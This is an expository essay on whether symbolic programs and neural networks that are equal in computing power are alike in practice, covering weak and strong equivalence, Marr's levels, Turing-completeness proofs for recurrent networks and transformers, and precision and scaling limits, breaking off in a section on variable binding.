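# Symbolic and Neural Models of Reasoning: Why Equal Computing Power Does Not Make Them Alike in Practice

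## What does it mean to say that two models of reasoning are equivalent?

A model of reasoning is an account, usually precise enough to run on a computer, of how a person or a machine gets from information to a conclusion. The two main kinds are symbolic and connectionist. A symbolic model applies explicit rules to structured expressions built from discrete symbols, much as a logician does in a proof. A connectionist model, or neural network, consists of simple units joined by weighted links, and a training procedure usually sets the weights from examples. The two approaches have competed since cognitive science began. Eliasmith and Bechtel (2003), in *Symbolic versus Subsymbolic Computation and Representation*, point to a symposium on information theory where, on 11 September 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described a program that proved theorems in logic, and Nathaniel Rochester and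 three colleagues described a simulation of assemblies of nerve cells.

In comparisons of symbolic and neural models, "equivalent" can mean that two classes of machine have the same computing power, that two particular models give the same answers, or that two particular models reach their answers in the same way. Evidence for one claim is often no evidence for another, so it helps to separate them before asking which is true.

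### A rule and a network

In his class notes, *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998), Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist and a leading defender of the symbolic view, gives an example of symbolic reasoning. If John is married either to Mary or to Susan, and he is not married to Susan, then he is married to Mary. The same reasoning works for any two sentences P and Q, because P follows from "P or Q" and "not Q" whatever the sentences mean. A machine can therefore draw the conclusion by inspecting only the form of the expressions.

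The same goes for a rule about height: if x is taller than y and y is taller than z, then x is taller than z. The letters x, y and z are variables, places that any name can fill. Given "Ann is taller than Ben" and "Ben is taller than Cara", a program matches the facts to the rule by setting x to Ann, y to Ben and z to Cara, then derives "Ann is taller than Cara".

A neural network computes with numbers. In the usual design, each unit multiplies the activity of every unit that feeds into it by the weight of the link between them, and its own activity depends on the sum. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described an early version, the perceptron, in 1958. Its learning procedure compares the output with the correct answer and, when they differ, raises or lowers the weights of the links from the active units. Rosenblatt proved in 1962 that this procedure will find weights that give the correct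 responses if such weights exist.

A network of this kind can represent the height problem with an input unit for each name in each position ("x is Ann", "x is Ben", "z is Cara" and so on) and two sets of output units, one for the taller person in the conclusion and one for the shorter. Nothing in this network corresponds to the written rule. Eliasmith and Bechtel contrast the two kinds of model in similar terms. Many explicitly encoded rules govern a symbolic computation, whereas one or a few mathematical formulas govern every unit in a network, and the weights determine the rest of its behaviour. They reject the common idea that symbolic models are digital and networks analogue, since network models almost always run on digital representations. They also note that a programmer can spread a symbolic program over many processors without turning it into a network.

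### Equal power and equal answers

Two kinds of machine are equivalent in power if they can compute the same set of functions, given enough resources. The standard of comparison is the universal Turing machine, an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape and can carry out any program. Eliasmith and Bechtel consider both symbolic systems and neural networks equal to it in power. The next section examines how far the proofs support this claim, and on what assumptions. If the claim holds, then for any program some network computes the same function, and for any network some program does. The claim does not establish that a particular network, such as one a researcher has just trained, computes a given program's function.

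Two particular models are weakly equivalent when they give the same output for every input in a stated domain, so whether they are equivalent can depend on the domain. Suppose one model applies the rule that if x is taller than y and y is taller than z, then x is taller than z. Assigning the names Ann, Ben and Cara to x, y and z in every possible order gives 6 puzzles, each a separate supposition because the six could not all be true together. A second model is a table with six entries, each pairing a puzzle's two premises with its conclusion. The rule and the table are weakly equivalent on these 6 puzzles, so no test limited to them can distinguish the two models.

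If we add a fourth person, Dan, there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ordered triples of different names, 18 of them new. The rule covers all 18 without any change, but the table has no entries for them.

What about a network that has learned the 6 perfectly? The 6 examples do not decide it, and one can see this by writing down two sets of weights that fit them equally well. In both, the output for the taller person copies whoever is in position x. They differ over the shorter person:

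- In the first set, a link of weight 1 runs from each "z is ..." unit to the output unit for the same name, so the network copies whoever is in position z.
- In the second set, the output units for Ann, Ben and Cara are on by default, a negative link switches off any name that appears as x or y, and Dan's unit has no links at all. The network picks out whichever of the three is left over.

With three names, the person left over is always the person in position z, and both networks get every example right. Testing them on one new triple is enough to tell them apart.

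| Model | Ann taller than Ben, Ben taller than Cara | Ann taller than Ben, Ben taller than Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Rule with variables | Ann taller than Cara | Ann taller than Dan |
| Table of six cases | Ann taller than Cara | no entry |
| Network that copies z | Ann taller than Cara | Ann taller than Dan |
| Network that picks the name left over | Ann taller than Cara | Ann taller than Cara |

Rosenblatt's theorem guarantees a set of weights that fits the examples, but it doesn't specify which set, and that depends on the details of the training. If all the weights start at zero, Dan's output units stay off throughout the 6 examples, as they should. There is no error to correct, so training never changes their weights, and the network cannot produce a conclusion that includes Dan. Of the 18 new triples, it will get the 12 with Dan in first or last position wrong. It may or may not get the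 other 6 right, where Dan is only the middle term, depending on the other weights.

The network's chance of handling Dan correctly also depends on how the names are coded. If each name is a pattern over two shared units (Ann 00, Ben 01, Cara 10, Dan 11), Ben and Cara already use the links that Dan's pattern needs. Weights that copy each unit across will handle Dan with no further training, though the training procedure could still settle on different weights.

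A learner fills this gap with its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a learner who hears that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to guess another valid string. Someone thinking of the number line might guess "3,4 -> 5", while someone who relies more on resemblance to the original characters might guess "3,4 -> 3". Both guesses are consistent with the example. The hand-written rule about height leaves no such gap, but only because its author decided in advance how it should extend to new names.

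### Agreement in procedure

Two models can be weakly equivalent over an unlimited domain and still compute their outputs differently. David Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* discusses an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan in which a computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and prints 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and then 126. An observer who saw only the first five outputs would have guessed that the machine prints whatever it receives. A formula that fits all six is (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n, since the long product is zero for the first five inputs and 120 for the sixth. The formula also predicts 727 for input 7, and we may suppose that the machine prints it. The programmer then reveals that the machine's last step is to add 2n − n rather than n. Both procedures give the same output for every n, so no output could have shown which one the machine used.

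Flanagan was inclined to accept both formulas as genuine explanations of what the computer does. Buller disagrees, and he seems to be right if the question is how the machine works. As descriptions of how it works, the two formulas imply different intermediate states, so at most one of them can be true.

Two models are strongly equivalent, in Pylyshyn's sense, when they produce the same outputs by the same procedure over the same representations. As Buller spells out this condition, every intermediate state S of the first procedure must have exactly one counterpart f(S) in the second, and whenever the first goes from S₁ to S₂, the second must go from f(S₁) to f(S₂). The two formulas are not strongly equivalent by this test, and neither are the rule about height and a table enlarged to all 24 triples.

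Whether two models follow the same steps depends on what counts as a step. In the chapter "Constraining Functional Architecture" of *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Pylyshyn argues that a description of a procedure always presupposes a functional architecture, the set of basic operations built into the machine. For example, looking up an entry by its name is one basic operation on an ordinary computer but a long search on Turing's tape machine. A model whose basic operations include "solve the problem" does not explain how the problem is solved, and there is no special reason to think that a model built from the basic operations of a commercial computer describes a mind.

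### What could show that two procedures are the same

Pylyshyn argues that psychologists can find evidence to distinguish weakly equivalent models, even though they observe only behaviour and such models give the same answers by definition. His reason is that different kinds of behaviour play different roles in a theory. A person's answers are what the model has to produce, while how long she took and what she muttered on the way are evidence about the process that produced those answers. In his view, a program that printed the right answer with an accurate prediction of the response time would not be enough, because the time should reflect the work the model actually performs.

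Pylyshyn's main measure is how the amount of work varies with the input. Finding an entry by name in a well-organised table takes roughly the same number of steps however many entries there are. When a Turing machine emulates that look-up, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of stored strings. The absolute figures mean little because they depend on the machine, but the way they vary with the input does not. Pylyshyn calls two programs complexity-equivalent when their work varies with the input in the same way. He treats this as necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence.

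In a longer version of the height problem, Ann is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Cara, Cara is taller than Dan, and so on. With k facts in order, a program that applies the rule step by step needs k − 1 applications to link the first person to the last. A table that already holds the answer for every chain needs one look-up. If people took steadily longer over longer chains, and reading time did not explain the increase, that would be evidence against the table as a model of how they reason. Pylyshyn's class notes pose a similar puzzle about a calculator that takes longer over the logarithms of large numbers than of small ones, yet is especially fast at the logarithm of 1. This pattern suggests that it calculates most logarithms but has that one stored.

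The best-known experiment of this sort is Saul Sternberg's, from 1966. As Buller describes it, subjects saw a list of one to six digits for 1.2 seconds and, two seconds later, a single digit, and had to say whether it had been on the list. Response times rose in proportion to the length of the list, so subjects apparently didn't check all the remembered digits at once. More surprisingly, the digit's position on the list made no difference. A search that stopped when it found the digit would have been quicker for digits near the start, so subjects seem to have gone through the entire list every time. That is less efficient than the procedure most programmers would write, so efficiency is a poor guide to which procedure a mind uses.

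Pylyshyn also accepts evidence of intermediate states from what people say when they think aloud, where their eyes move, and which mistakes they make. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton, for example, traced children's apparently careless subtraction errors to many specific faulty sub-procedures. Such evidence can show that an operation has parts, but there may also be parts that people don't report. People miss steps when they describe their reasoning, and they sometimes invent steps afterwards.

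Response times can also mislead. A computer may be slow because a disk arm had further to travel, which is not evidence about its program. People may be slow because they are acting out what they think would happen. In a study by the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn, subjects memorised a map and took longer to "see" a second place in their mental image the further it lay from the first. Many researchers concluded that mental images have spatial extent. When Pylyshyn's group instead asked subjects to imagine a light going off at one place and coming on at another, distance no longer affected their response times. Pylyshyn argued that a pattern that changes with the task, or with what people believe about it, comes from their knowledge and not from the basic operations of the mind.

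Buller raises a deeper objection, that response times cannot decide between rival procedures. Most defenders of the symbolic view have held that the same mental step can be a different kind of brain event on different occasions. If so, there is no reason to expect it always to take the same time. Pylyshyn had already conceded much of this. He says that it would be an empirical discovery if each elementary operation took a roughly constant time, and that agreement among several methods would justify assuming it. Buller wants researchers to study procedures and the brain together. The difficulty is milder for artificial networks, because an engineer can count their operations. Researchers can also change a network's internal states and watch the effect, using tools that Griffiths and colleagues point out are impractical to use on people.

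### Marr's three levels

The distinction between giving the same answers and following the same procedure fits into a wider scheme that the vision scientist David Marr set out in *Vision* (1982). Marr held that any system that processes information can be studied at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why that is the right problem, the algorithmic level covers the representations it uses and the procedure that operates on them, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Griffiths and colleagues recall Marr's comparison with bird flight, in which aerodynamics explains why wings give lift, and feathers, muscles and bones explain how a particular animal flies.

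Weakly equivalent models compute the same function within the stated domain, so they agree at the computational level, which describes what is computed. Strongly equivalent models also agree at the algorithmic level. Neither relation requires the same hardware. The rule about height and the 24-entry table could run on the same laptop and give the same answers for four people, but still differ at the algorithmic level.

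Some of the argument about symbols and networks comes from confusing Marr's levels. Griffiths and colleagues think that conclusions that conform to logic don't show that people apply logical rules in their heads, because logic may describe the problem correctly while a network-like process approximates the solution. On their view, symbolic descriptions still belong at the computational level, whatever the algorithm turns out to be. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The non-redundant contributions of Marr's three levels of analysis*, argue more generally that each level contributes something the others cannot replace.

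### Where equivalent models can still differ

In practice, the differences first appear in how the models generalise. Models that give the same answer on every case examined so far can give different answers on the next one, as the two networks did for Dan. Tests establish weak equivalence only for the inputs they cover, and the inputs that matter for a trained network are usually ones that the tests don't cover.

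Two models that always give the same answers can still differ in how much memory they need as problems grow. The rule about height is one line long for any number of people, while a complete table needs 60 entries for five people and 970,200 for a hundred. Claims about equal power usually assume unlimited memory, which makes this difference irrelevant. But a real machine with fixed storage would run out, and a learner who had to see each entry once would need a great many examples. The time two models need can also differ as problems grow, as with the longer and longer chains of facts.

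Explanation is harder to measure. Pylyshyn observes that an unlimited number of models fit any finite set of observations, and that a theory with as many adjustable parts as data points explains none of them. The table is such a theory, since every new case requires a new entry. He also describes a sealed box that emits electrical pulses. A double pulse nearly always comes before a single one, except after a certain longer sequence, when the order reverses. A program that reproduces this pattern would be easy to write but would reveal almost nothing about the box, which is transmitting English words in Morse code. The double pulse is the letter *i*, the single pulse is *e*, the longer sequence is *c*, and the pattern is a spelling rule. If the box sent German instead, the pattern would disappear even though the wiring was the same.

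## What has been proved about neural networks simulating symbol-processing machines?

The claim that neural networks and symbolic programs have equal computing power rests on proofs by construction. A mathematician chooses each weight in a network and shows that the network carries out the steps of a symbol-processing machine, usually the one Alan Turing described in 1936.

A Turing machine has an unlimited tape divided into cells. The machine is always in one of finitely many states, and its head reads one cell at a time. A finite table of rules determines what it does next. A typical rule is "in state A, on reading 1, write 0, move one cell to the left and stay in state A". The machine stops when it enters a halting state, and the contents of the tape are its output. To add 1 to a binary number, it can start at the right-hand end and move left, changing each 1 to 0, until it reaches a 0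 or a blank cell, where it writes 1 and halts. This turns 1011 into 1100, and the same rules work for a number of any length. A class of systems is Turing-complete if, for every Turing machine, some member of the class computes the same function.

To match a Turing machine, a network needs a control that applies the rules and unlimited memory. The control is fairly easy to build from units, but the memory is harder, and the proofs differ mainly in where the memory is located.

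### Threshold units and logic

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled nerve cells as threshold units, which output 1 if the weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. A unit with two inputs of weight 1 computes "and" if its threshold is 2 and "or" if its threshold is 1. A unit with a single input of weight −1 and a threshold of 0 computes "not". These units can be combined to build any logical circuit and, if the links form loops, any finite automaton, which is roughly a Turing machine's control without the tape. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) trace both constructions to McCulloch and Pitts in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*.

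A fixed network of threshold units, however, cannot store an unlimited tape. Ten units have at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of activity. Suppose such a network reads a row of a's and then a row of b's, and has to decide whether the rows are equally long. There are 1,025 possible counts of a's from 0 to 1,024, so at least two of them must leave the network in the same pattern. It will then give both the same answer when the same row of b's follows, even if only one of them matches that row. More units can allow the network to handle longer rows, but any fixed number will still fail on some input.

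### Universal approximation

In *Multilayer feedforward networks are universal approximators* (1989), Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved that feed-forward networks, in which activity passes from input to output without loops, can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as one likes. The network needs only one layer of units between input and output, provided that layer is large enough.

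Approximating a curve with a staircase shows why. To approximate x² for x between 0 and 1, a network can start with a constant output of 0.05 and add nine steep units that switch on in turn as x² passes 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, each adding 0.1. The error is at most 0.05. With 99 units, it can be kept to at most 0.005.

The guarantee covers only the stated range, whereas a one-line program for squaring also works outside it. At x = 2, for example, the nine-unit network still outputs 0.95, although x² is 4.

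Levelt (1990), in *Are multilayer feedforward networks effectively Turing Machines?*, showed that the theorem does not give feed-forward networks the power of Turing machines, although some researchers took it to do so. A finite measure of approximation cannot capture a process that applies its rules an unlimited number of times. A feed-forward network also passes every input through the same number of layers and always produces an answer, whereas a Turing machine may need a million steps for one input and never halt on another.

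### A tape inside a number

Siegelmann and Sontag stored the memory in the activity of single units. Their 1991 paper, *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, described a universal network of fewer than 100,000 units. Their 1992 version needs about a thousand, and a full journal article followed in 1995.

Their network is recurrent: its links form loops, so the activities at one moment feed into those at the next. Each unit takes a weighted sum, adds a constant and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1, so anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. An activity can therefore be any fraction in that range, with any number of digits.

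The digits hold a stack, a pile of symbols in which one can see, add or remove only the top item. Siegelmann and Sontag write a stack of bits as a single number q in base 4, using the digit 1 for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. The stack 1,0 (top first) is 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125, and the empty stack is 0. Every stack operation then becomes simple arithmetic:

| Operation | Formula | Applied to the stack 1,0 (q = 0.8125) |
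|---|---|---|
| Read the top bit | clip(4q − 2) | clip(1.25) = 1 |
| Test whether anything is there | clip(4q) | clip(3.25) = 1, so it is not empty |
| Pop (remove the top bit) | 4q − 2 × top − 1 | 3.25 − 2 − 1 = 0.25, the stack 0 |
| Push 0 | q/4 + 1/4 | 0.453125, the stack 0,1,0 |
| Push 1 | q/4 + 3/4 | 0.953125, the stack 1,1,0 |

Dividing by 4 moves every digit down one place and makes room for a new one at the top. Multiplying by 4 moves every digit up one place, so the old top digit moves in front of the point, and the pop formula subtracts it.

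Base 4 leaves a gap between the values of stacks with 0 on top and those with 1 on top, so the network can tell them apart. A stack with 0 on top has a value of at least 0.25 and less than 0.5, and a stack with 1 on top has a value of at least 0.75 and less than 1. No stack has a value between 0.5 and 0.75, so 4q − 2 can rise from 0 to 1 over that interval. With ordinary binary fractions, the two groups would meet at 0.5, and no finite weight could separate them cleanly.

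The control must also select one operation at each step. These units can't multiply one activity by another, so the control can't multiply the wanted result by 1 and the others by 0. Siegelmann and Sontag used the clipping instead. For an operation's result q and a control signal c that is either 0 or 1, a unit computes clip(q + c − 1). This equals q when c is 1 and 0 when c is 0, because q − 1 clips to 0. Jordan Pollack had described a universal network with multiplying units in 1987 and conjectured that the multiplication was necessary, which Siegelmann and Sontag's proof showed to be false.

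One stack is not enough to simulate a tape, because reaching a buried symbol means discarding everything above it. With two stacks, the network can move symbols from one to the other instead. The left stack holds the cells to the left of the head, with the nearest on top, and the right stack holds the cell under the head and everything to its right. Suppose the tape is 0110 and the head is on the third cell. Both stacks then contain 1, 0 from the top, and each has the value 0.8125. To write 0 and move right, the network pops the right stack, which leaves 0.25, and pushes 0 onto the left stack, which gives 0.453125. The pop and the push are two rows of the table above.

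The remaining units are the finite control, with one unit for each state except the starting state. Each step of the machine takes four updates of the network, so T steps take about 4T updates plus the time to read the input. To simulate a universal machine, Siegelmann and Sontag needed 84 states and 12 × 84 + 50 = 1,058 units. This network can run a different program by taking a different input, with no change to its weights.

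The network also has the Turing machine's limits. No general method can decide, from the weights and starting activities of such a network, whether a given unit will ever reach 0, because that method would also decide which Turing machines halt. Knowing all the weights therefore does not guarantee that one can predict what a network will do.

### Programs that simulate networks

Proving the converse, that a Turing machine can simulate a neural network, is much easier, and Siegelmann and Sontag treat it as obvious. If the weights and starting activities are fractions, a Turing machine can multiply, add and clip them just as the network does. The converse holds for any network on a digital computer, since a program is already running it. But that program is a long list of arithmetic operations and need not contain anything like the rule about height.

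Idealised networks whose weights are arbitrary real numbers are an exception. Such a weight can have an endless string of digits that no program could generate, so no digital computer can store it. *Analog computation via neural networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) states in its abstract that these networks are more powerful than Turing machines, even in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length).

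### Chains of thought as tapes

A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, passes a sequence of tokens, such as words, through a fixed number of layers, with no loop inside the network. In each layer, a position gathers information from others by attention. The network scores those positions for relevance and averages their vectors, giving more weight to higher scores. The loop comes from running the model repeatedly, adding each token it produces to the input for the next run. The growing text is called a chain of thought, and it can serve as memory, like a Turing machine's tape.

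Jorge Pérez and colleagues gave the first proof that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine in 2019, and published a fuller version in 2021. Their transformer produces one output for each step of the Turing machine, and uses attention to retrieve what the machine's head last wrote in the current cell. The proof assumes numbers stored as exact fractions, an unlimited number of steps, and an encoding that gives each position its index. It also assumes hard attention, which takes only the positions with the highest score.

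Real transformers use softmax attention, which gives every position in view some share of the weight, so it is hard to pick out one cell in a long text. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by simulating a counter machine instead. A counter machine has a few counters that hold whole numbers and a finite control that can add to a counter, subtract from it and test whether it is zero. Three counters, besides those that hold the input, are enough to match any Turing machine.

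The transformer writes a token for each step it takes, and works out a counter's value by counting the tokens written so far instead of storing the value. To check whether a string contains an even number of a's, for example, it keeps writing "subtract 2" tokens as long as the number of a's minus twice the number of those tokens is above zero. With four a's, this difference goes 4, 2, 0, and the model accepts. With three, it goes 3, 1, −1, no rule applies, and the model rejects.

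Counting is enough, and the transformer needs no positional information, when the order of the letters doesn't matter or when the input consists of blocks of distinct letters, such as a's followed by b's. Arbitrary inputs do require positional information, and Jiang and colleagues prove that without it their counting programs cannot recognise palindromes. They add a relative positional encoding, a fixed table of which positions may count which others, which is the same for every Turing machine. The model pads the text with dummy tokens until the text's length, written in binary, encodes where each letter occurs in the input. This takes at least 2^(m+1) tokens for an input of m letters, so a 20-letter input grows to more than two million tokens before the simulation starts.

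The proof by Jiang and colleagues also assumes that each weight has a fixed number of bits, while the values computed inside the network are not rounded. The network multiplies its attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length, which keeps attention focused in long texts, and some of its units compute exact step functions. The chain of thought may be as long as necessary. The proof specifies the weights, although Jiang and colleagues also show that an idealised learner would find suitable ones.

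### When one transformer is not enough

In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) reach a largely negative conclusion about single transformers. They ask only whether a transformer can give the same final output as a Turing machine on every input for which the machine halts, which is weak equivalence over an unlimited domain. For many Turing machines, no choice of weights lets a transformer with fixed precision and a standard positional encoding do this.

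The sums 1+1, 1+1+1 and so on all have different answers, so a transformer that computes them must distinguish every length. With rounding, the positional encoding starts to repeat after some number of positions. Attention can't distinguish all the lengths either, because extra copies of a pattern that is already common enough don't change the rounded result. So beyond some length, the transformer gives the same output for two different sums. A chain of thought doesn't help, because each of its tokens is also the same for both sums.

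Qiao and colleagues' results for unlimited precision are conditional. Changing one token in a text of length n alters the output scores by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, where L is the number of layers, and this limit shrinks towards zero as the text grows. A transformer that must prefer the right token by a fixed margin will therefore fail to simulate any machine whose answer can depend on a single symbol, once the input is long enough. Without the margin requirement, they show only that, under certain conditions, training has zero probability of producing a suitable transformer. They leave the unconditional question open.

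This need not contradict Jiang and colleagues, because the theorems are about different networks. Qiao and colleagues assume attention scores that stay within fixed bounds and units that respond gradually, whereas Jiang and colleagues use scores that grow with length and units whose output jumps. Qiao and colleagues also describe the softmax result as needing a different transformer for each maximum input length, but Jiang and colleagues define a single transformer for inputs of any length. Still, one could argue that a network whose attention scores depend on the length is not entirely fixed.

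Qiao and colleagues' positive result applies to agents, systems that call a transformer repeatedly and keep their working notes in an external memory. In each cycle, one call checks whether to stop and another works out a single step of the Turing machine, while simple tools pass information between the modules and update the memory. The machine's unlimited storage is outside the network, so the transformers can have fixed precision.

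| Result | Precision | Number of steps | Positional information | Who sets the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siegelmann and Sontag, recurrent network | Exact fractions, no limit on digits | Unlimited, about four updates per machine step | None, as bits arrive one at a time | The designers |
| Pérez and colleagues, transformer | Exact fractions | Unlimited | The index of each position | The designers |
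| Jiang and colleagues, transformer | Fixed bits per weight, exact internal values | Unlimited chain of thought | None for some inputs, a fixed relative encoding for the rest | The designers, or an idealised learner |
| Qiao and colleagues, single transformer (not Turing-complete) | Fixed | Unlimited chain of thought | A standard relative encoding, which repeats after rounding | Anyone, as no weights suffice |
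| Qiao and colleagues, agent | Fixed for each machine, more for machines with more states | Unlimited cycles, one machine step in each | A standard relative encoding | The designers |

### Hadley's objection

People have often used theorems of this kind as evidence about the mind. LibreTexts' *Connectionist Computations*, a textbook overview, describes networks as "sophisticated enough to serve as plausible models for cognitive science" because they can act as universal Turing machines. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks networks are too weak in principle to model thought, but the computer scientist Robert Hadley argued that it proves little more. His paper *Cognition and the Computational Power of Connectionist Networks* (Hadley, 1999) deals with feed-forward networks and finite automata, and a longer article of the same name (Hadley, 2000) adds Turing-equivalent networks.

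Hadley objects that universal approximation covers functions from numbers to numbers, and an approximately correct formula is often a different formula. There are infinitely many formulas, so any code that maps them into a finite range must place some of them arbitrarily close together. A small numerical error could then turn a theorem into a falsehood. He also points out, as Levelt had, that a network that always answers after a fixed number of layers cannot replace a theorem prover that may run forever.

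Hadley's main point holds for the stack code. Two stacks that differ only in their fifth bit are 2/4⁵, or about 0.00195, apart, so a network with errors of up to 0.001 could confuse them. But Hadley overstates the problem when he says that there is always another encoding between any two. There is none between 0.75 (the stack 1) and 0.8125 (the stack 1,0). The difficulty also depends on requiring the network to output the whole formula at once, as a single number. Siegelmann and Sontag's network outputs its answer one bit at a time, and a transformer writes one token at a time, so neither has to do this.

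Hadley also borrows Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's argument that a programmer can give a computer more memory without changing its program, whereas adding units to a network changes what it computes. The objection is reasonable for the feed-forward networks Hadley had in mind, but it does not apply to a transformer with a chain of thought or to an agent, because lengthening the text or enlarging the external memory does not change the weights.

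Hadley objects that Turing-equivalent networks rely on infinite precision and are contrived, fragile and barely tolerant of noise. The objection about infinite precision applies to networks with arbitrary real weights, the subject of the 1994 article he cites. It is too strong for the 1992 networks, which use fractions as weights and need only finitely many digits at any moment, although the number of digits, like the length of a Turing machine's tape, has no upper limit.

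The network is fragile in a way that a Turing machine is not, because a longer tape doesn't require a more accurate head. In the network, every pop multiplies an error in the stack's value by 4. An error of 0.001 grows to 0.256 after four pops, which is wider than the gap of 0.25 between the values for stacks with 0 on top and those with 1 on top.

The word "contrived" also seems fair. Every fourth state of Siegelmann and Sontag's network corresponds to one state of the machine it simulates, so the two are strongly equivalent if four updates count as one step. But the designers built this correspondence into the network. The result shows that some network reasons exactly as a given program does, not that networks in general do, or that brains do. Turing-completeness is also too common to be a strong reason for accepting a model of the mind. Even a machine with a handful of counters is Turing-complete,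 and hardly anyone would take it as a model of how people reason.

Hadley granted that a network which merely implements a classical program would be of great interest if it revealed how something like a brain could run one. That would require explaining how the network acquired its weights, but in these proofs the designer sets the weights or an idealised learner finds them.

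## Do equivalent models cope equally well as problems grow?

The proofs of equal power rely on a network having as many digits or steps as it needs. In practice, both networks and computers running symbolic programs have fixed limits. As problems grow, the two can reach their limits at very different problem sizes, depending on how they store information, how many steps they take, how they tie values to variables and how often they make mistakes.

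### Precision

Siegelmann and Sontag's network stores a stack of bits as a base-4 fraction in the activity of a single unit. Each base-4 digit takes two binary digits, so each bit on the stack uses two bits of precision. The usual 32-bit number format in neural networks has 24 significant bits, enough for a stack of 12. When a thirteenth bit is pushed, the computer has to round the number, which destroys the bit at the bottom. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) puts the limit at roughly 15 pushes, but the exact figure for 24 significant bits is 12.

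The network needs about 2,000 bits of precision to represent a tape of 1,000 bits, which is a modest increase in storage. The problem is that it has to pack all those bits into one or two numbers and do exact arithmetic down to the last digit, whereas a program that fills one memory location can move on to the next.

Korsky and Berwick (2019) give a short proof in *On the Computational Power of RNNs* that a recurrent network with fixed precision is a finite automaton. A network with m units that each store k bits has 2^(mk) possible patterns of activity. The current pattern and the next input symbol determine the next pattern, so one can treat each pattern as a state and write out the network as a finite table of transitions.

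This extends the earlier argument about ten threshold units to ten units of 32 bits, which have 2³²⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶. A laptop with fixed memory is also a finite automaton, and it can still run programs. The useful question is how quickly a given task uses up the available states.

Counting uses up bits slowly. A number with 24 significant bits can count to more than 16 million, although it can hold a stack of only 12 items. Weiss and colleagues therefore asked which recurrent networks can count while reading their input one symbol at a time, with no extra time after the last symbol. Their simplest task was to recognise a row of a's followed by an equally long row of b's. A counter does this by adding 1 for each a, subtracting 1 for each b and checking for zero.

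How well a recurrent network can count as inputs grow depends on the design of its units. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), each memory cell has "gates", values between 0 and 1 that control how much old content it keeps and how much new input it adds. With both gates fully open, the cell adds 1 or −1 to its content, so it works as a counter. Networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive sums unchanged and turn negative ones into 0, can also count if one unit counts up for the a's and another for the b's. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), however, the new activity is a weighted average of the old activity and a proposed value between −1 and 1. The activity always stays in that range, so the differences between counts must get smaller as the counts get higher. Simple recurrent networks that squash their activity into the same range have the same problem.

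Weiss and colleagues describe counting in LSTMs and ReLU networks as unbounded, whereas Korsky and Berwick classify fixed-precision ReLU networks as finite automata. The two claims are compatible if the first is about counters whose range can grow. On actual hardware, a counter eventually reaches its limit, but much later than a stack would.

Weiss and colleagues then trained small, ten-dimensional LSTMs and GRUs on this task and on a harder one with equal-length runs of a's, b's and c's.

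| Task | Longest rows in training | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rows of a's and b's | 100 | Correct up to 256 | Accepts one b too many once the rows exceed 38 |
| Equal rows of a's, b's and c's | 50 | Correct up to 100 | Accepts 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's |

The LSTMs had learned to count, since individual cells rose steadily through the a's and fell through the b's. They failed on longer rows because their gates were not quite fully open. If a cell adds 0.99 for each a but subtracts only 0.98 for each b, it will be off by a whole unit after 100 pairs. A program's counter adds exactly 1 every time, so it stays accurate until it overflows. The GRU's errors within the training range can't be due to a lack of bits, since 32 bits are easily enough to count to 38. They reflect what the network learned in training, not what it could represent.

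Counters also can't replace a stack. A machine with a fixed number of counters that reads each symbol once cannot recognise palindromes, because it would need to remember the letters' order as well as their number.

### Steps

A program can repeat a loop as many times as the input requires. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so in a single pass, a longer input adds operations that run in parallel but doesn't lengthen the longest sequence of operations that depend on one another.

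Suppose a transformer receives a list of facts such as "Ann is taller than Ben" and "Ben is taller than Cara", in shuffled order, and has to find the shortest person in the chain. If each layer follows one link, 20 layers can follow 20 links. A better method is to join links in pairs. After one round, each person is linked to the person two places down, and this distance doubles with every further round. Ten rounds then cover 1,024 links, and 20 cover more than a million. Any fixed number of rounds still has a limit. Complexity theorists generally expect that no method would let a transformer of fixed depth and limited precision follow chains of every length, but proving this would settle a long-standing open question about computation.

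A chain of thought removes the limit by adding passes. The model writes "Ben", looks up who comes after Ben, writes "Cara", and continues. Each pass has to follow only one link, and the text stores the result for the next pass. The number of sequential steps can therefore grow with the problem, as it does in a program.

But the total work grows faster. With ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so a text of 1,000 tokens requires about 500,000 comparisons each time the model uses attention, and a text of 10,000 tokens requires about 50 million. A program with an index of the facts needs one look-up per link. The two could therefore go through the same people in the same order without being complexity-equivalent in Pylyshyn's sense. The transformer's fixed depth also has an advantage, because the model can process all the words of a long input at once.

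### Binding variables with a pool of units

A reasoner applying the rule about height must temporarily assign a name to each variable. A symbolic program does this by writing an entry in memory. Touretzky (1987), in *Issues in Symbol Processing*, argued that intelligent behaviour requires something like this because it has to deal with combinations that nobody specified in advance. For example, if John goes to a restaurant where Mary works, we expect her to bring the menu and him to read it, and we expect the same of any other customer and waitress.

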